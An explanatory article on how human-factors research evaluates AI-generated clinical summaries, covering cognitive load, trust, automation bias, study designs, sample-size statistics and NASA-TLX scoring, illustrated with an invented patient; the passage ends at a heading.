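# Cognitive load, trust and missed errors: how human-factors research tests AI-generated summaries in healthcare

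## What AI summaries ask of clinicians, and the concepts used to study it

An AI summary is text that a language model condenses from a patient's record or a recorded conversation for a clinician to read, edit or sign. Hospitals and clinics have adopted these tools because the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds a patient's notes, results, orders and messages, often contains more than a clinician has time to read. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which notes grew 60% longer over a decade, and an analysis of 100 million patient encounters in which clinicians spent over five minutes reviewing a single chart.

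Human factors is the study of how people perform with their tools and in their working conditions. Researchers who apply it to AI summaries focus more on the clinician than on the model. They test whether the work becomes less demanding, whether clinicians rely on a summary only as much as its quality warrants, and whether they still catch errors. The model's accuracy alone does not answer these questions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found a single randomized trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning. In that trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%, so much of its advantage did not carry over to the physicians.

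### The tools and the clinician's part in them

A chart summary is meant to replace the work of reading a patient's full record before a visit. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) measured how long that work takes. Seven British general practitioners wrote 70 simulated records, each covering ten consultations, then summarized one another's. They needed a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds to read and absorb a record, and the standard appointment in their system lasts ten minutes. GPT-4 produced its summary in 16 seconds. Hospital records are much larger. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes charts of hundreds to thousands of notes, which clinicians piece together by moving from screen to screen.

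A hospital course summary is the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. The clinician edits an AI draft and signs it. The text then enters the record, and the next doctor works from it. Emergency departments write a shorter equivalent for patients they send home.

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, note that busy staff often finish encounter summaries late or never, and they cite a 79% higher rate of readmission within seven days when the summary is missing. This is an association, and patients without a summary may also differ in other ways.

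An ambient scribe records a visit and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician can check against a fresh memory of the visit. Other tools draft replies to patients' messages, which the clinician edits and sends to patients, who can seldom spot a clinical mistake. Diagnostic suggestions differ because they are opinions about the patient, and no source text can show whether they are right. They are relevant here because much of the older research on over-reliance used them.

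According to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), these tools all shift the clinician from decision-maker to reviewer, the "final filter" for whatever the model produces. How hard it is to check the text depends on what the clinician can compare it with. Chart summaries are probably the hardest to check, because a doctor reads one when she has not read the record and so has no knowledge of the record to compare it with.

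### One summary from record to signature

Mrs Hale, an invented patient, is 74 and has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form and can lead to a stroke. For years she took apixaban, an anticoagulant, which slows clotting. In March she went into hospital with a bleeding stomach ulcer, and the team there stopped the apixaban. They wrote in the discharge summary that her own doctor should decide after six weeks whether to restart it. In May she comes to the clinic with a cough. Dr Amin, who has never met her, reads an AI summary of her chart. It mentions the atrial fibrillation and the ulcer but leaves out the stopped apixaban.

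The fact could have dropped out at more than one point, starting with the selection of notes. Kahl and colleagues tested a chart-summary tool from Epic, a large vendor of record software, at UC San Diego Health. The tool drew on hospital discharge summaries, emergency physicians' notes and outpatient physicians' notes, so a nurse's record of a phone call about Mrs Hale's tablets would never have reached the model. Input and output together also had to fit into 8,192 tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One physician complained that this limit had cut a summary down to two notes. The tool ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and later models accept far longer inputs. That largely solves the problem of the token limit, but it doesn't add the types of note that the tool leaves out.

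The model then condenses the selected notes into a few sentences, and sometimes omits content even when the right note was selected. Ten physicians left free-text comments on 147 of the tool's summaries, and 46 comments concerned missing information, compared with 5 about hallucinated or otherwise wrong information. One summary omitted a kidney transplant work-up recorded in one of its source notes. These counts are weak evidence of how often each fault occurred, because physicians can only comment on gaps they notice. Kahl and colleagues point out that missing information is harder to detect than invented information, so the comments, if anything, understate the gaps.

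Williams and colleagues counted faults more directly. They had GPT-4 summarize 100 emergency department notes, and two emergency medicine residents compared each summary with its note. Their definitions are worth having exactly:

- An inaccuracy contradicts the note: the summary gives an eye-movement test for dizziness as positive when it was negative.
- A hallucination is fabricated content whose correct value appears nowhere in the note, such as a rheumatology follow-up that nobody had arranged.
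- An omission is information in the note that the reviewer judged relevant and the summary lacks. "Missing content" is the better name, since "omission error" has another meaning below.

Inaccuracies appeared in 10% of the summaries, hallucinations in 42% and missing content in 47%. A third of the summaries had no faults. The hallucination figure is inflated, because 15 of the 48 hallucinations in the reviewers' breakdown were cases where the model had filled in words that the hospital had blacked out to protect patients' identities, which would not happen with a live record. Most faults were minor. One senior physician rated their potential harm on a scale from 0 to 7; the average was 0.57, and only three errors scored 4 or more. Two of those three were missing content, one a stroke alert and the other a measurement of eye pressure.

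The models were already old at publication, so the percentages are not a guide to current rates. The kinds of error are still relevant. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization*, a study of summaries made from recorded conversations, still warns of incorrect medications, diagnoses and management plans.

Two further faults are easy to miss within these categories because every part of the sentence may have a true source. The first is getting the order of events wrong. In the study by Shemtob and colleagues, a summary attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medication to worsening control of the disease. According to the record, the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and the blood test that would show control had not yet taken place. The second is presenting outdated information as current. Williams and colleagues found summaries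 that gave the plan from a shift handover, which was to wait for laboratory results and psychiatric advice, as the final plan, when the final plan was that the patient could safely go home.

Mrs Hale's summary could easily have had this last fault. Suppose a clinic note from January lists apixaban twice a day, and the summary keeps that line but omits that the drug was stopped in March. Because of that omission, Dr Amin would read that her patient takes an anticoagulant, which was true in January but no longer is.

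People make such mistakes too. In the British comparison, raters found 11 instances of incorrect information in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians' summaries, and they judged the AI summaries less likely to leave out something important. But raters agreed that a summary was free of superfluous information in 40.5% of ratings for GPT-4, compared with 91.9% for clinicians. The records were simulated, and the blinding was weak, since raters guessed the author correctly nine times out of ten. Still, it is fair to compare an AI summary with what a clinician would otherwise have done, whether that was writing a summary or hurriedly skimming the record.

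Dr Amin carries out the last step. Kahl and colleagues put the responsibility for verifying the text on the physician, who would be liable for acting on an error. Researchers use the remaining concepts to study whether someone in her position can verify the text reliably.

### Cognitive load

Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on a person's limited attention and working memory, the small store that holds what they are currently thinking about. Sánchez gives the capacity of working memory as about four chunks of information, and Young and Sewell (2015), in *Applying cognitive load theory to medical education*, call it the bottleneck of cognitive load theory. The theory comes from research on learning and divides the load into three parts.

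Intrinsic load comes from the task itself. For Dr Amin, it includes weighing Mrs Hale's risk of stroke against her risk of another bleed, which is hard even with a well-organized chart. Extraneous load comes from everything that does not serve the task, such as the six screens, the copied paragraphs and the list of childhood illnesses. Germane load is the effort of building and refining schemas, the organized knowledge kept in long-term memory for reuse, as *Using Cognitive Load Theory to Improve Teaching in the Clinical Workplace* explains. For Dr Amin, this is the effort of forming a picture of how this patient's heart, stomach and medicines affect one another.

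The status of the third part, germane load, is uncertain. The original theory had only intrinsic and extraneous load. Researchers added germane load later, and more recent accounts treat it as part of intrinsic load. *Transforming clinical reasoning*, which applies the theory to AI support for clinicians, acknowledges this but keeps all three parts for clarity.

The distinction is still useful for AI summaries. The tools are meant to remove extraneous load, such as the six screens. But reading through the notes is also how a doctor gets to know the patient, and a summary may remove some of that effort too. AHRQ raises a similar worry about ambient scribes. People remember information better when they have produced it themselves than when they have only read it, so clinicians who no longer write their notes may recall less about their patients.

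An AI summary also adds a verification burden, which is the effort of checking the output against its sources. Most studies measure total load by asking people to report it, usually on a questionnaire such as the NASA-TLX, which rates a task on six scales. "Workload" here means this reported load. A single total cannot show which part of the load has fallen.

### Trust, reliance and the errors that follow

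Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a tool will help when it matters, while reliance is what a person does with the tool's output. Dr Amin might say in a survey that she does not trust AI summaries and then, with eleven patients waiting, act on Mrs Hale's summary without opening any of the notes. A colleague might praise the tool and still check every drug it lists. Researchers who ask only about trust would misjudge how much both doctors rely on the tool.

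The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the tool when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Sánchez describes behaviour that might achieve this as calibrated reliance, in which the clinician forms her own hypotheses first, treats the output as one piece of evidence and investigates any disagreement. At the other extreme, the output anchors her judgement and she defers to it when they disagree. He presents these as two ends of a continuum, not as two types of doctor he has observed. Calibrated reliance fits diagnostic suggestions better than chart summaries, since a doctor who already had her own view of the chart would have little need for a summary.

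Poor reliance leads to two kinds of user error. If the summary states that Mrs Hale takes apixaban and Dr Amin renews the prescription, she makes a commission error, which means following wrong automated output, and her patient's ulcer may bleed again. If the summary leaves out the apixaban and Dr Amin treats the cough and sends Mrs Hale home, she makes an omission error, which means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Nobody decides whether to restart the drug, and the patient remains without protection against a stroke. Missing information is harder to notice than a wrong statement, which may conflict with something the reader knows.

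Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own search for information and judgement. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes clinicians who accept a system's guidance and stop looking for confirming evidence, an effect reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. In Mrs Hale's case, the hospital's discharge summary was one click away. Dr Amin showed automation bias if she would have opened it without the tool but didn't because the AI summary seemed to cover the hospital stay. A missed error alone does not prove this, because she might have skipped the discharge summary anyway. Or she might have read it and wrongly assumed that the hospital would handle the restart, which is a mistake of judgement and has little to do with automation.

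Automation complacency is reduced checking of an automated system, typically after it has proved reliable. In her first week with the tool, Dr Amin compared every summary with the latest hospital letter. After two hundred sound summaries, she has stopped checking. According to Challen and colleagues, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are handling several tasks and when their shift is nearly over, all of which are likely in a Thursday evening clinic.

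Vigilance is sustained attention to rare events, which here are errors in mostly sound text. It can fail even in someone who is still checking. Dr Amin may intend to read every summary carefully but only skim the thirtieth.

Researchers don't agree on where automation bias ends and complacency begins. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, separates them by the type of system error. Incorrect advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice exposes complacency. Under this definition, the renewed prescription is an example of automation bias and the forgotten restart is an example of complacency. Other researchers count both kinds of user error as automation bias, so a study's label is not a reliable description of what its participants did. It is safer to check which kind of error the text contained and whether the clinician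 opened the source.

### Two ideas from automation research

Long before language models, Bainbridge (1983) described the problems of supervising automated systems in *Ironies of Automation*, which dealt with process plants and flight decks. She observed that designers automate because they regard human operators as unreliable, but then leave those operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, chiefly monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, and operators do not monitor a system well once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Requiring clinicians to sign an AI-generated draft may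 have the same weakness, since they could sign it without noticing what it says.

Automation also makes it harder for operators to take over. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only watched an automated process lacks that feel and has to act on minimal information when something goes wrong. Doctors get much the same feel for a patient by reading the chart before a visit. Bainbridge also feared that unused skills would fade, a problem now known as deskilling.

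Only part of Bainbridge's argument applies to AI summaries. She called the operators' task impossible because they could not check a computer's decisions in real time. Dr Amin can check any line of a summary, since the text doesn't change and its source is in the same software, but checking takes time and effort. The half-hour limit comes from work on watching for faint signals, so it can't be applied exactly to reading prose. Bainbridge's demand that automatic systems should fail obviously still applies, and a language model's summary doesn't meet it, because its errors read as fluently as its correct statements.

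She also reported evidence that automation does not always reduce workload. In one study, operators performed worse with computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. In another, an autopilot helped in a complex cockpit simulator, but people did better by hand when they had only one control loop to manage. An aid that helps clinicians with a 2,000-note chart may therefore hinder them with a short one.

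The second idea is about why checking lapses. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly studied separately. They found that complacency appears when people do several things at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Experts show it as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias leads to both omission and commission errors. It also affects experts and teams, and Parasuraman and Manzey report that training and instructions cannot prevent it. They concluded that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of where attention goes, and that the person, the situation and the system together shape both.

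Complacency therefore looks less like laziness. When Dr Amin compares a summary with its sources, she has less attention for the patient in front of her, and if her last two hundred comparisons found no errors, moving her attention elsewhere is close to reasonable. A reminder to review all AI content carefully does not change this trade-off. An experiment whose participants only check summaries removes the competing demands that produce complacency, so it will probably make clinicians look more careful than they are at work.

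### Work removed or checking not done

Suppose that Dr Amin used to spend seven minutes on a new patient's chart, now spends one, and sincerely reports a lower workload. The tool may have saved her six minutes of unnecessary work, such as opening screens and skipping copied text. It may also have replaced time she would have spent reading the hospital's discharge summary, where she would have found the line about apixaban. Measuring her time and asking about her workload would produce the same results in both cases.

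When clinicians' effort falls with an AI summary, the central question is whether the tool removed work or the clinicians checked less. AHRQ notes the irony that organizations often adopt AI tools to lighten cognitive burden, but clinicians may review the output less carefully to get that benefit. Checking a chart summary fully for missing content requires reading the chart, so the summary would save no work. Clinicians therefore have to skip some checking for the tool to be useful. A study must record what clinicians catch, as well as how hard they feel they worked, to find out whether the errors they miss are harmless or serious, such as an error involving the anticoagulant apixaban.

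## Choosing a study design

Patients are affected by the errors that remain after a clinician has read a summary and acted on it, and a model's accuracy alone doesn't measure these. Suppose a model makes a serious error in 10 of every 100 summaries, and clinicians who have learned to be wary of it catch 6. The next version makes only 5 such errors, but clinicians now check less and catch 1. Clinicians miss four errors per 100 summaries with both versions, even though the newer one makes half as many.

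*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) describes an "AI chasm" in medicine. Some algorithms match experts in computer tests, but there is little good evidence that they improve clinicians' performance or patients' outcomes. One proposed reason is that researchers neglect human factors and small early trials in real clinics.

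Some faults also lie outside the model. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) describes how UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, introduced an ambient scribe. The team had simplified the note template and dropped an automatic list of the visit's diagnoses. Diagnostic coding accuracy fell from 79% to 35%, then recovered once the team restored the list and retrained the users. Testing the scribe's transcripts for errors would not have revealed this problem.

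Accuracy figures also don't measure the extra time and mental effort a tool can require of its user. In the opinion piece *Cognitive Load*, the radiologist Ghodasara recalls an algorithm that flagged a scan for a blocked artery without marking the location. He searched for five extra minutes, found nothing and kept wondering whether he or the algorithm was wrong.

Studies should therefore test clinicians using the tool under working conditions. The trade publication EHRIntelligence reports that a commentator named Goodman similarly wants clinical tests of summarization models before they become widely available. But Gleason, Kidu and colleagues (2026) write in *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* that most AI tools for patient messages reach clinicians long before anyone has studied them with realistic data and users. They built a sandbox, a test environment separate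 from the live record, and ran 6,941 real messages through it. Some draft replies were long and generic and missed the patient's concern. It makes sense to find such faults before taking up clinicians' time, but the sandbox could not show how the drafts would affect clinicians' work.

### From the laboratory to the rollout

A laboratory simulation gives researchers the most control. They write the cases, so they know the right answers, and they can plant errors in drafted text without endangering a patient. They can also give every participant the same case and vary only the summary, so any difference in decisions must come from the summary or from chance. The method is older than AI summaries. *The Impact of Electronic Health Records on Family Physicians* used simulated virtual visits to measure how much work record software creates for doctors.

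A simulation can show that an effect exists and what causes it, but not how often it occurs at work. Participants know that researchers are watching, and no patients are waiting. They may also use the tool for only an hour, which is too short to develop the complacency that follows months of sound output. The choice of participants matters too. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues, 2026) tested a scribe on medical students' notes from practice examinations with standardized patients (people trained to play a patient). Experienced physicians might use the same drafts differently.

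In a randomized crossover, each clinician works both with and without the tool, in random order. *Impact of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Cognitive Load* is a small example from real clinics. Forty clinicians each picked two comparable clinic sessions, used an AI scribe in one and their usual method in the other, and rated their workload after each. Each clinician's ratings are compared only with their own, so it doesn't matter that some people rate all work as harder than others do.

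Crossovers are vulnerable to learning and carry-over. Learning means people improve with practice, either with the tool or at the study's task. Randomising the order spreads general practice effects evenly over the two conditions, but it can't make up for inexperience with the tool. Carry-over means the first condition changes behaviour in the second. A physician who has just spent an afternoon without typing may rate her next ordinary clinic as worse than she otherwise would. Chart summaries pose a more basic problem, because a doctor who has read a summary can't then read the same patient's chart without knowing what the summary said. Researchers therefore have to use different patients of similar difficulty. Each dropout also removes a comparison. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, lists a crossover in which 18 of 20 participants completed both phases.

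The length of a study can reverse its result. I.M. Matters (2025), a publication of the American College of Physicians, reports on a scribe program in 14 primary care practices. After-hours work was 32.1% above its starting level on day 10 and 41.7% below it by day 50, so researchers who stopped after two weeks would have concluded that the scribe increased after-hours work. Learning probably explains the change, but without random assignment there could be other causes.

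A parallel-group trial assigns each clinician to one condition throughout, which avoids carry-over and leaves time for habits to form. It needs more participants because it compares different people. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomized 238 outpatient physicians to one of two scribes or usual care for two months. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the trial measured the effect of having access to a scribe, which is probably smaller than the effect of using one at every visit.

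Physicians know whether they have a scribe, and this lack of blinding matters most when the outcome is their own opinion. Physicians with DAX Copilot, one of the two products, reported a task load about 40 points lower than the control group on a 400-point scale, but the time they spent writing notes did not differ significantly. The work may have become easier without taking less time, or the ratings may reflect physicians' pleasure at having a new tool and their colleagues' resentment at waiting for one. These two results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Researchers can at least blind the people who judge the notes or count the missed errors.

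In a stepped-wedge trial, all participants eventually get the tool, but they start at randomly assigned times. Afshar and colleagues chose this design because UW Health could not equip everyone at once and had promised access to all. They randomized 66 clinicians to three waves over 24 weeks. The website Rethinking Clinical Trials gives the starting points as weeks 1, 7 and 13. Clinicians who are still waiting serve as a comparison group, so researchers can estimate what would have changed without the tool, for example because of a quieter season or better staffing. Statisticians call these background changes secular trends. They have to adjust for the calendar period because more people have the tool later in the trial, and any general improvement could otherwise be mistaken for its effect. Because the last wave started in week 13, the second half of the UW Health trial had no waiting group.

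Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, point out that in any long study of commercial AI, the vendor can update the tool without notice, so the scribe tested in week 15 may differ from the one tested in week 2. Their trial also enrolled only clinicians who were willing to use the scribe. Randomization makes the waves of participants comparable with one another, but the results may not apply to reluctant clinicians.

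A before-and-after study is the easiest design to fit into an ordinary rollout, but it usually provides the weakest evidence of cause. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* surveyed volunteers in six US health systems before and after 30 days with a scribe, with no control group. Volunteers often differ from their colleagues. In the program that I.M. Matters describes, 66 of 181 eligible clinicians enrolled, and they had larger patient panels than those who didn't (691 patients against 544). Clinicians may also volunteer when their workload is at its worst, and that workload would probably have eased without any tool.

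In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) report that average workload across 14 emergency departments fell from 72 to 32 on a 100-point scale after clinicians got access to an AI scribe. But of 329 clinicians, only 25 answered the first survey and 15 the second, and they were largely different people. All 15 used the scribe, whereas only half of all clinicians ever did. The health system also introduced a new note template at the same time. The confidence interval for the fall, 30 to 50 points, accounts for chance but not for these problems.

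Kashiouris and colleagues had better evidence on editing time because they could compare AI-assisted and conventional notes by the same clinician. They found no significant difference. But clinicians chose which visits to record and used the scribe less often for the most urgent patients, so the two sets of notes covered different mixes of patients.

### Choices that change the answer

The comparator, or what the tool is compared with, can matter as much as the design. Suppose researchers give Mrs Hale's case to three groups of physicians and count how many raise the question of restarting her anticoagulant. With the chart alone, 70% do, compared with 90% with a corrected AI summary that mentions the stopped drug and only 30% with the faulty AI summary. These invented results could support opposite conclusions about the tool. The rate with the faulty summary is 60 percentage points lower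 than with the corrected summary and 40 points lower than with the chart. Yet if only one summary in ten has such a fault, the tool's overall rate is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%, which is higher than the chart's 70%.

A hospital deciding whether to adopt an AI summary tool needs to compare clinicians' performance with and without it, using summaries that contain errors about as often as they do in practice. Researchers who want to know how far clinicians compensate for errors need to compare a faulty summary with a corrected version, because the two differ only in the error.

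A human-written summary is the right comparator when a person would otherwise write the summary, as at hospital discharge. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared the two kinds for 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. The comparison tested the text but didn't show what a physician would have done with the draft before signing it. For chart summaries before a clinic visit, there is often no human-written version to compare against.

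If a study sets no time limit, physicians without the tool can read the whole chart and those with it can check every line of the summary. The tool then looks safer but less useful than it would in a ten-minute appointment. Researchers can base the limit on real appointment lengths, or vary it to see whether physicians catch a smaller share of errors when they have less time.

Doctors who know a patient can check a summary against their own memory. Mrs Hale's regular doctor might notice at once that the summary doesn't mention that her apixaban was stopped. When a study uses invented patients, no participant has this knowledge, just as Dr Amin doesn't. That is realistic for an emergency department or a first visit, but it probably understates how well family doctors would do with their own patients.

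Participants will look for errors if they know that some drafts contain them, or if they find one in each of the first three drafts, whatever the instructions were. To measure ordinary checking, researchers need to place a few errors among many sound drafts and give only the general warning that the real tool carries. This is a mild deception, so it needs ethical approval and an explanation afterwards. It also takes a lot of participants' time, which tempts researchers to use few physicians and many errors.

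### How much information the observations carry

Suppose 20 physicians each review 4 faulty drafts and catch 24 of the 80 errors, a catch rate of 30%. The 80 observations are not independent, because a careful physician will tend to catch several errors and a hurried one none. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this similarity as the share of the total variation that comes from differences between physicians. The design effect is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of the estimate:

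design effect = 1 + (drafts per physician − 1) × ICC

With an ICC of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, so the 80 observations carry as much information as 80 / 1.6 = 50 independent ones. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or about 0.065, and the approximate 95% confidence interval is 30% ± 1.96 × 6.5 percentage points, or 17% to 43%. An analyst who ignored the clustering would report an interval of 20% to 40%.

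Adding more drafts per physician has diminishing returns. If the same 20 physicians reviewed 40 faulty drafts each, the 800 observations would be worth about 91 independent ones, and no number of drafts could bring that figure above 20 / 0.2 = 100. Recruiting more physicians helps more. The study also needs a variety of errors. If all 20 physicians review the same four drafts, those four errors might happen to be easy to spot, which the formula does not account for.

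When repeated measurements from the same person are similar, researchers can estimate a rate less precisely but can detect changes within each person more easily. Afshar and Baumann assumed an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.65 between repeated well-being scores from the same clinician, which makes it easier to detect a change after the tool is introduced.

Serious harm is rare, so a small study will often record none. By the rule of three, if a study finds no events in *n* independent cases, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*. A pilot with 100 summaries and no harm is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, since at that rate the chance of seeing no harm in 100 cases is 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. In a clinic that reads 200 summaries a day, a 3% rate would mean six harmful ones daily. To bring the limit down to 1 in 1,000, researchers need about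 3,000 harm-free cases, and more if the cases all come from a few physicians and so aren't independent. The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed any harm.

### What DECIDE-AI covers

Vasey and colleagues developed DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting early, small-scale studies in which an AI system affects real care, with 151 experts from 18 countries. Its definition of decision support includes systems that supply information about a particular patient, so the guideline can apply to chart summaries as well as diagnostic suggestions. The checklist has 17 items specific to AI and 10 that would suit almost any study.

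Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, reprint the full checklist. Several items concern the clinicians:

- how researchers recruited and trained them, how experienced they were and how often they used the system
- which human-factors methods the researchers used, how usable the system proved and how performance changed with practice
- how often users agreed with the system, why they departed from it and whether it changed their minds
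- which errors occurred, how often, from what apparent cause, and whether anyone could correct them

Study reports also give the system's version and any changes made during the study, to address the problem of silent updates. Vasey and colleagues insist on studying human factors in live use even after good laboratory work, because a simulation won't reveal every problem. They treat users as study participants alongside patients. A control group is optional, since early studies are usually too small to prove a benefit.

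The checklist leaves out trust because in 2022 there was no accepted way to measure it in clinical AI. Its item on agreement doesn't fill the gap for summaries, since a physician who accepts 95% of drafts unchanged may not have checked them. Following the checklist also doesn't make a study sound or satisfy regulators, who have their own requirements. For example, researchers who never examined learning can meet the item on learning by saying so and explaining why.

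Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues applied the DECIDE-AI checklist to 19 studies of AI for glaucoma. On average, the studies reported 84.7% of the generic items but only 30.3% of the AI-specific ones. None of the studies cited DECIDE-AI, and about half were published before it or in the same month, so the figures are weak evidence of whether the guideline works.

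## Measuring cognitive load

Researchers infer cognitive load, which can't be observed directly, from clinicians' ratings, how well they cope with an extra task, changes in their eyes, heart or brain activity, or the time they spend. Ratings are the most common measure. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Bang, 2026) reviewed 21 studies that had used a validated questionnaire on workload or burnout, and 16 of them used the NASA-TLX or a version of it.

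### How the NASA-TLX works

The questionnaire comes from aviation research. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, drew on ratings of ten possible causes of workload in 16 experiments, which ranged from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulations. They settled on six scales, which NASA's manual defines as follows:

- Mental demand: how much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task required.
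- Physical demand: how much pushing, pulling, turning and other bodily activity it required.
- Temporal demand: how much time pressure the person felt from the pace of the task.
- Performance: how successful they think they were, and how satisfied they are with that.
- Effort: how hard they had to work, mentally and physically, to perform as they did.
- Frustration: how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they felt.

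After the task, the person marks a point on each scale, a line with 20 equal intervals, and researchers convert the mark to a number from 0 to 100. Five of the scales run from low to high, but the performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high number on it means the person thinks they did badly. According to NASA's instructions, this order has confused some people.

The person then sees the scales two at a time, in all 15 pairs, and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they pick a scale, from 0 to 5, is its weight. Weighting allows for differences in what people mean by workload. For example, some think of time pressure, while others feel that the workload must have been low if they did well.

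Suppose Dr Amin prepares for Mrs Hale's visit by reading the chart and then fills in the questionnaire:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | 300 | 15 | 970 |

Her weighted score is 970 / 15 = 64.7. Her raw score, the unweighted average of the six ratings, is 300 / 6 = 50. The weighted score is higher because the scales she picked most often are mostly the ones she rated highest, and physical demand had a weight of zero.

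If Dr Amin had misread the performance line and marked 70 when she meant 30, her weighted score would have been 70 and her raw score 56.7. A few such mistakes in a small study could hide a real effect or create a false one.

Many researchers now skip the weights. *The Impact of Electronic Health Records on Family Physicians* explains that collecting them takes time and complicates scoring. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) cites research in which weighted and raw scores correlated so highly that the weights seemed redundant, at least in some cases. But a high correlation does not make the scores interchangeable. If every doctor's weighted score were 15 points above their raw score, the correlation would be perfect, but comparing a weighted study with a raw one would introduce a 15-point error.

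*Weight watchers* points out that people who find two scales equally important can't express this directly, because every paired comparison forces a choice. Anyone who chooses consistently ends up with the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, as Dr Amin did. The top scale therefore gets a third of the total weight and the bottom scale gets none, even if the person considers all six nearly equal.

### Short versions and mismatched ranges

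The Physician Task Load (PTL) keeps four of the six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand and effort. Researchers add up the ratings, so the score runs from 0 to 400. Dr Amin's would be 80 + 10 + 70 + 60 = 220.

In *Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability as a Predictor of Task Load*, Melnick, Harry and colleagues (2020) left out the other two scales, frustration and performance, because they seemed to measure distress more than workload. When they grouped questions by how people's answers varied together, both scales fell into the same group as emotional exhaustion and depersonalization, two components of burnout. As a benchmark, the 848 US physicians they surveyed had a mean PTL of 262.5 for a typical working day, with a standard deviation of 71.7. Physical demand averaged 47.8, the lowest of the four remaining scales. It counts for a quarter of the possible PTL score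 even when the task is reading at a desk, where an AI summary could hardly reduce it.

Other studies keep only the scales for mental demand, temporal demand and effort, on which Dr Amin's ratings average 70. Depending on the scoring method, the same ratings for the same ten minutes of work give a score of 50 (raw), 55 (the PTL divided by four), 64.7 (weighted) or 70 (three scales), all out of 100.

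Researchers also use different ranges. *The impact of the patient's initial NACA score*, a study of emergency physicians, rated each scale from 0 to 20, and *Examiner workload comparison* used 0 to 10. This formula puts any score on a 100-point range:

converted score = 100 × (score − lowest possible score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

On a scale from 0 to 100, a rating of 13 on a scale from 0 to 20 becomes 65. To convert a change between two scores, researchers multiply it by 100 and divide by the width of the original range, so a fall of 40 points on the PTL, which has a 400-point range, becomes a fall of 10. To convert a single score, they also need to know the lowest possible score. Bang lists a study of chest X-ray software with a mean workload of 1.86 on a seven-point scale, which converts to 14 if the scale ran from 1 to 7, but to 31 if it ran from 0 to 6.

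Such mistakes reach published reviews. Bang summarizes the effects of AI documentation tools as reductions of 14 to 40 points "on the 100-point scale". The upper figure appears to include the randomized trial of DAX Copilot, in which the 40-point difference was on the PTL's 400-point scale, equivalent to 10 points out of 100. The 40-point fall in the emergency department surveys by Kashiouris and colleagues was out of 100, so it was four times as large, but the evidence for it was much weaker.

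Converting scores to the same range does not make them comparable if the versions include different scales. If a summary tool cut Dr Amin's frustration from 50 to 20 and changed nothing else, her raw score would fall by 5 points, but her PTL would not change because it excludes frustration. Bang therefore did not combine total scores from different versions and instead pooled each scale, such as mental demand, separately. He divided each difference by the standard deviation to remove the units. This makes the result depend on how much participants' scores varied, so the same 10-point improvement looks larger in a group of clinicians with similar scores than in a more varied group.

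Labels such as "high workload" don't help much in comparing studies either, because the cutoffs differ. *Factors influencing fatigue, mental workload and burnout among Chinese health care workers* classes scores from 41 to 60 as moderate, while *Examiner workload comparison* classes scores from 50 to 79 as high. Dr Amin's raw score of 50 is moderate by the first standard and high by the second. Studies are easier to compare if they report each scale separately, give its range, and state whether the total is weighted.

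### Whether the ratings can be believed

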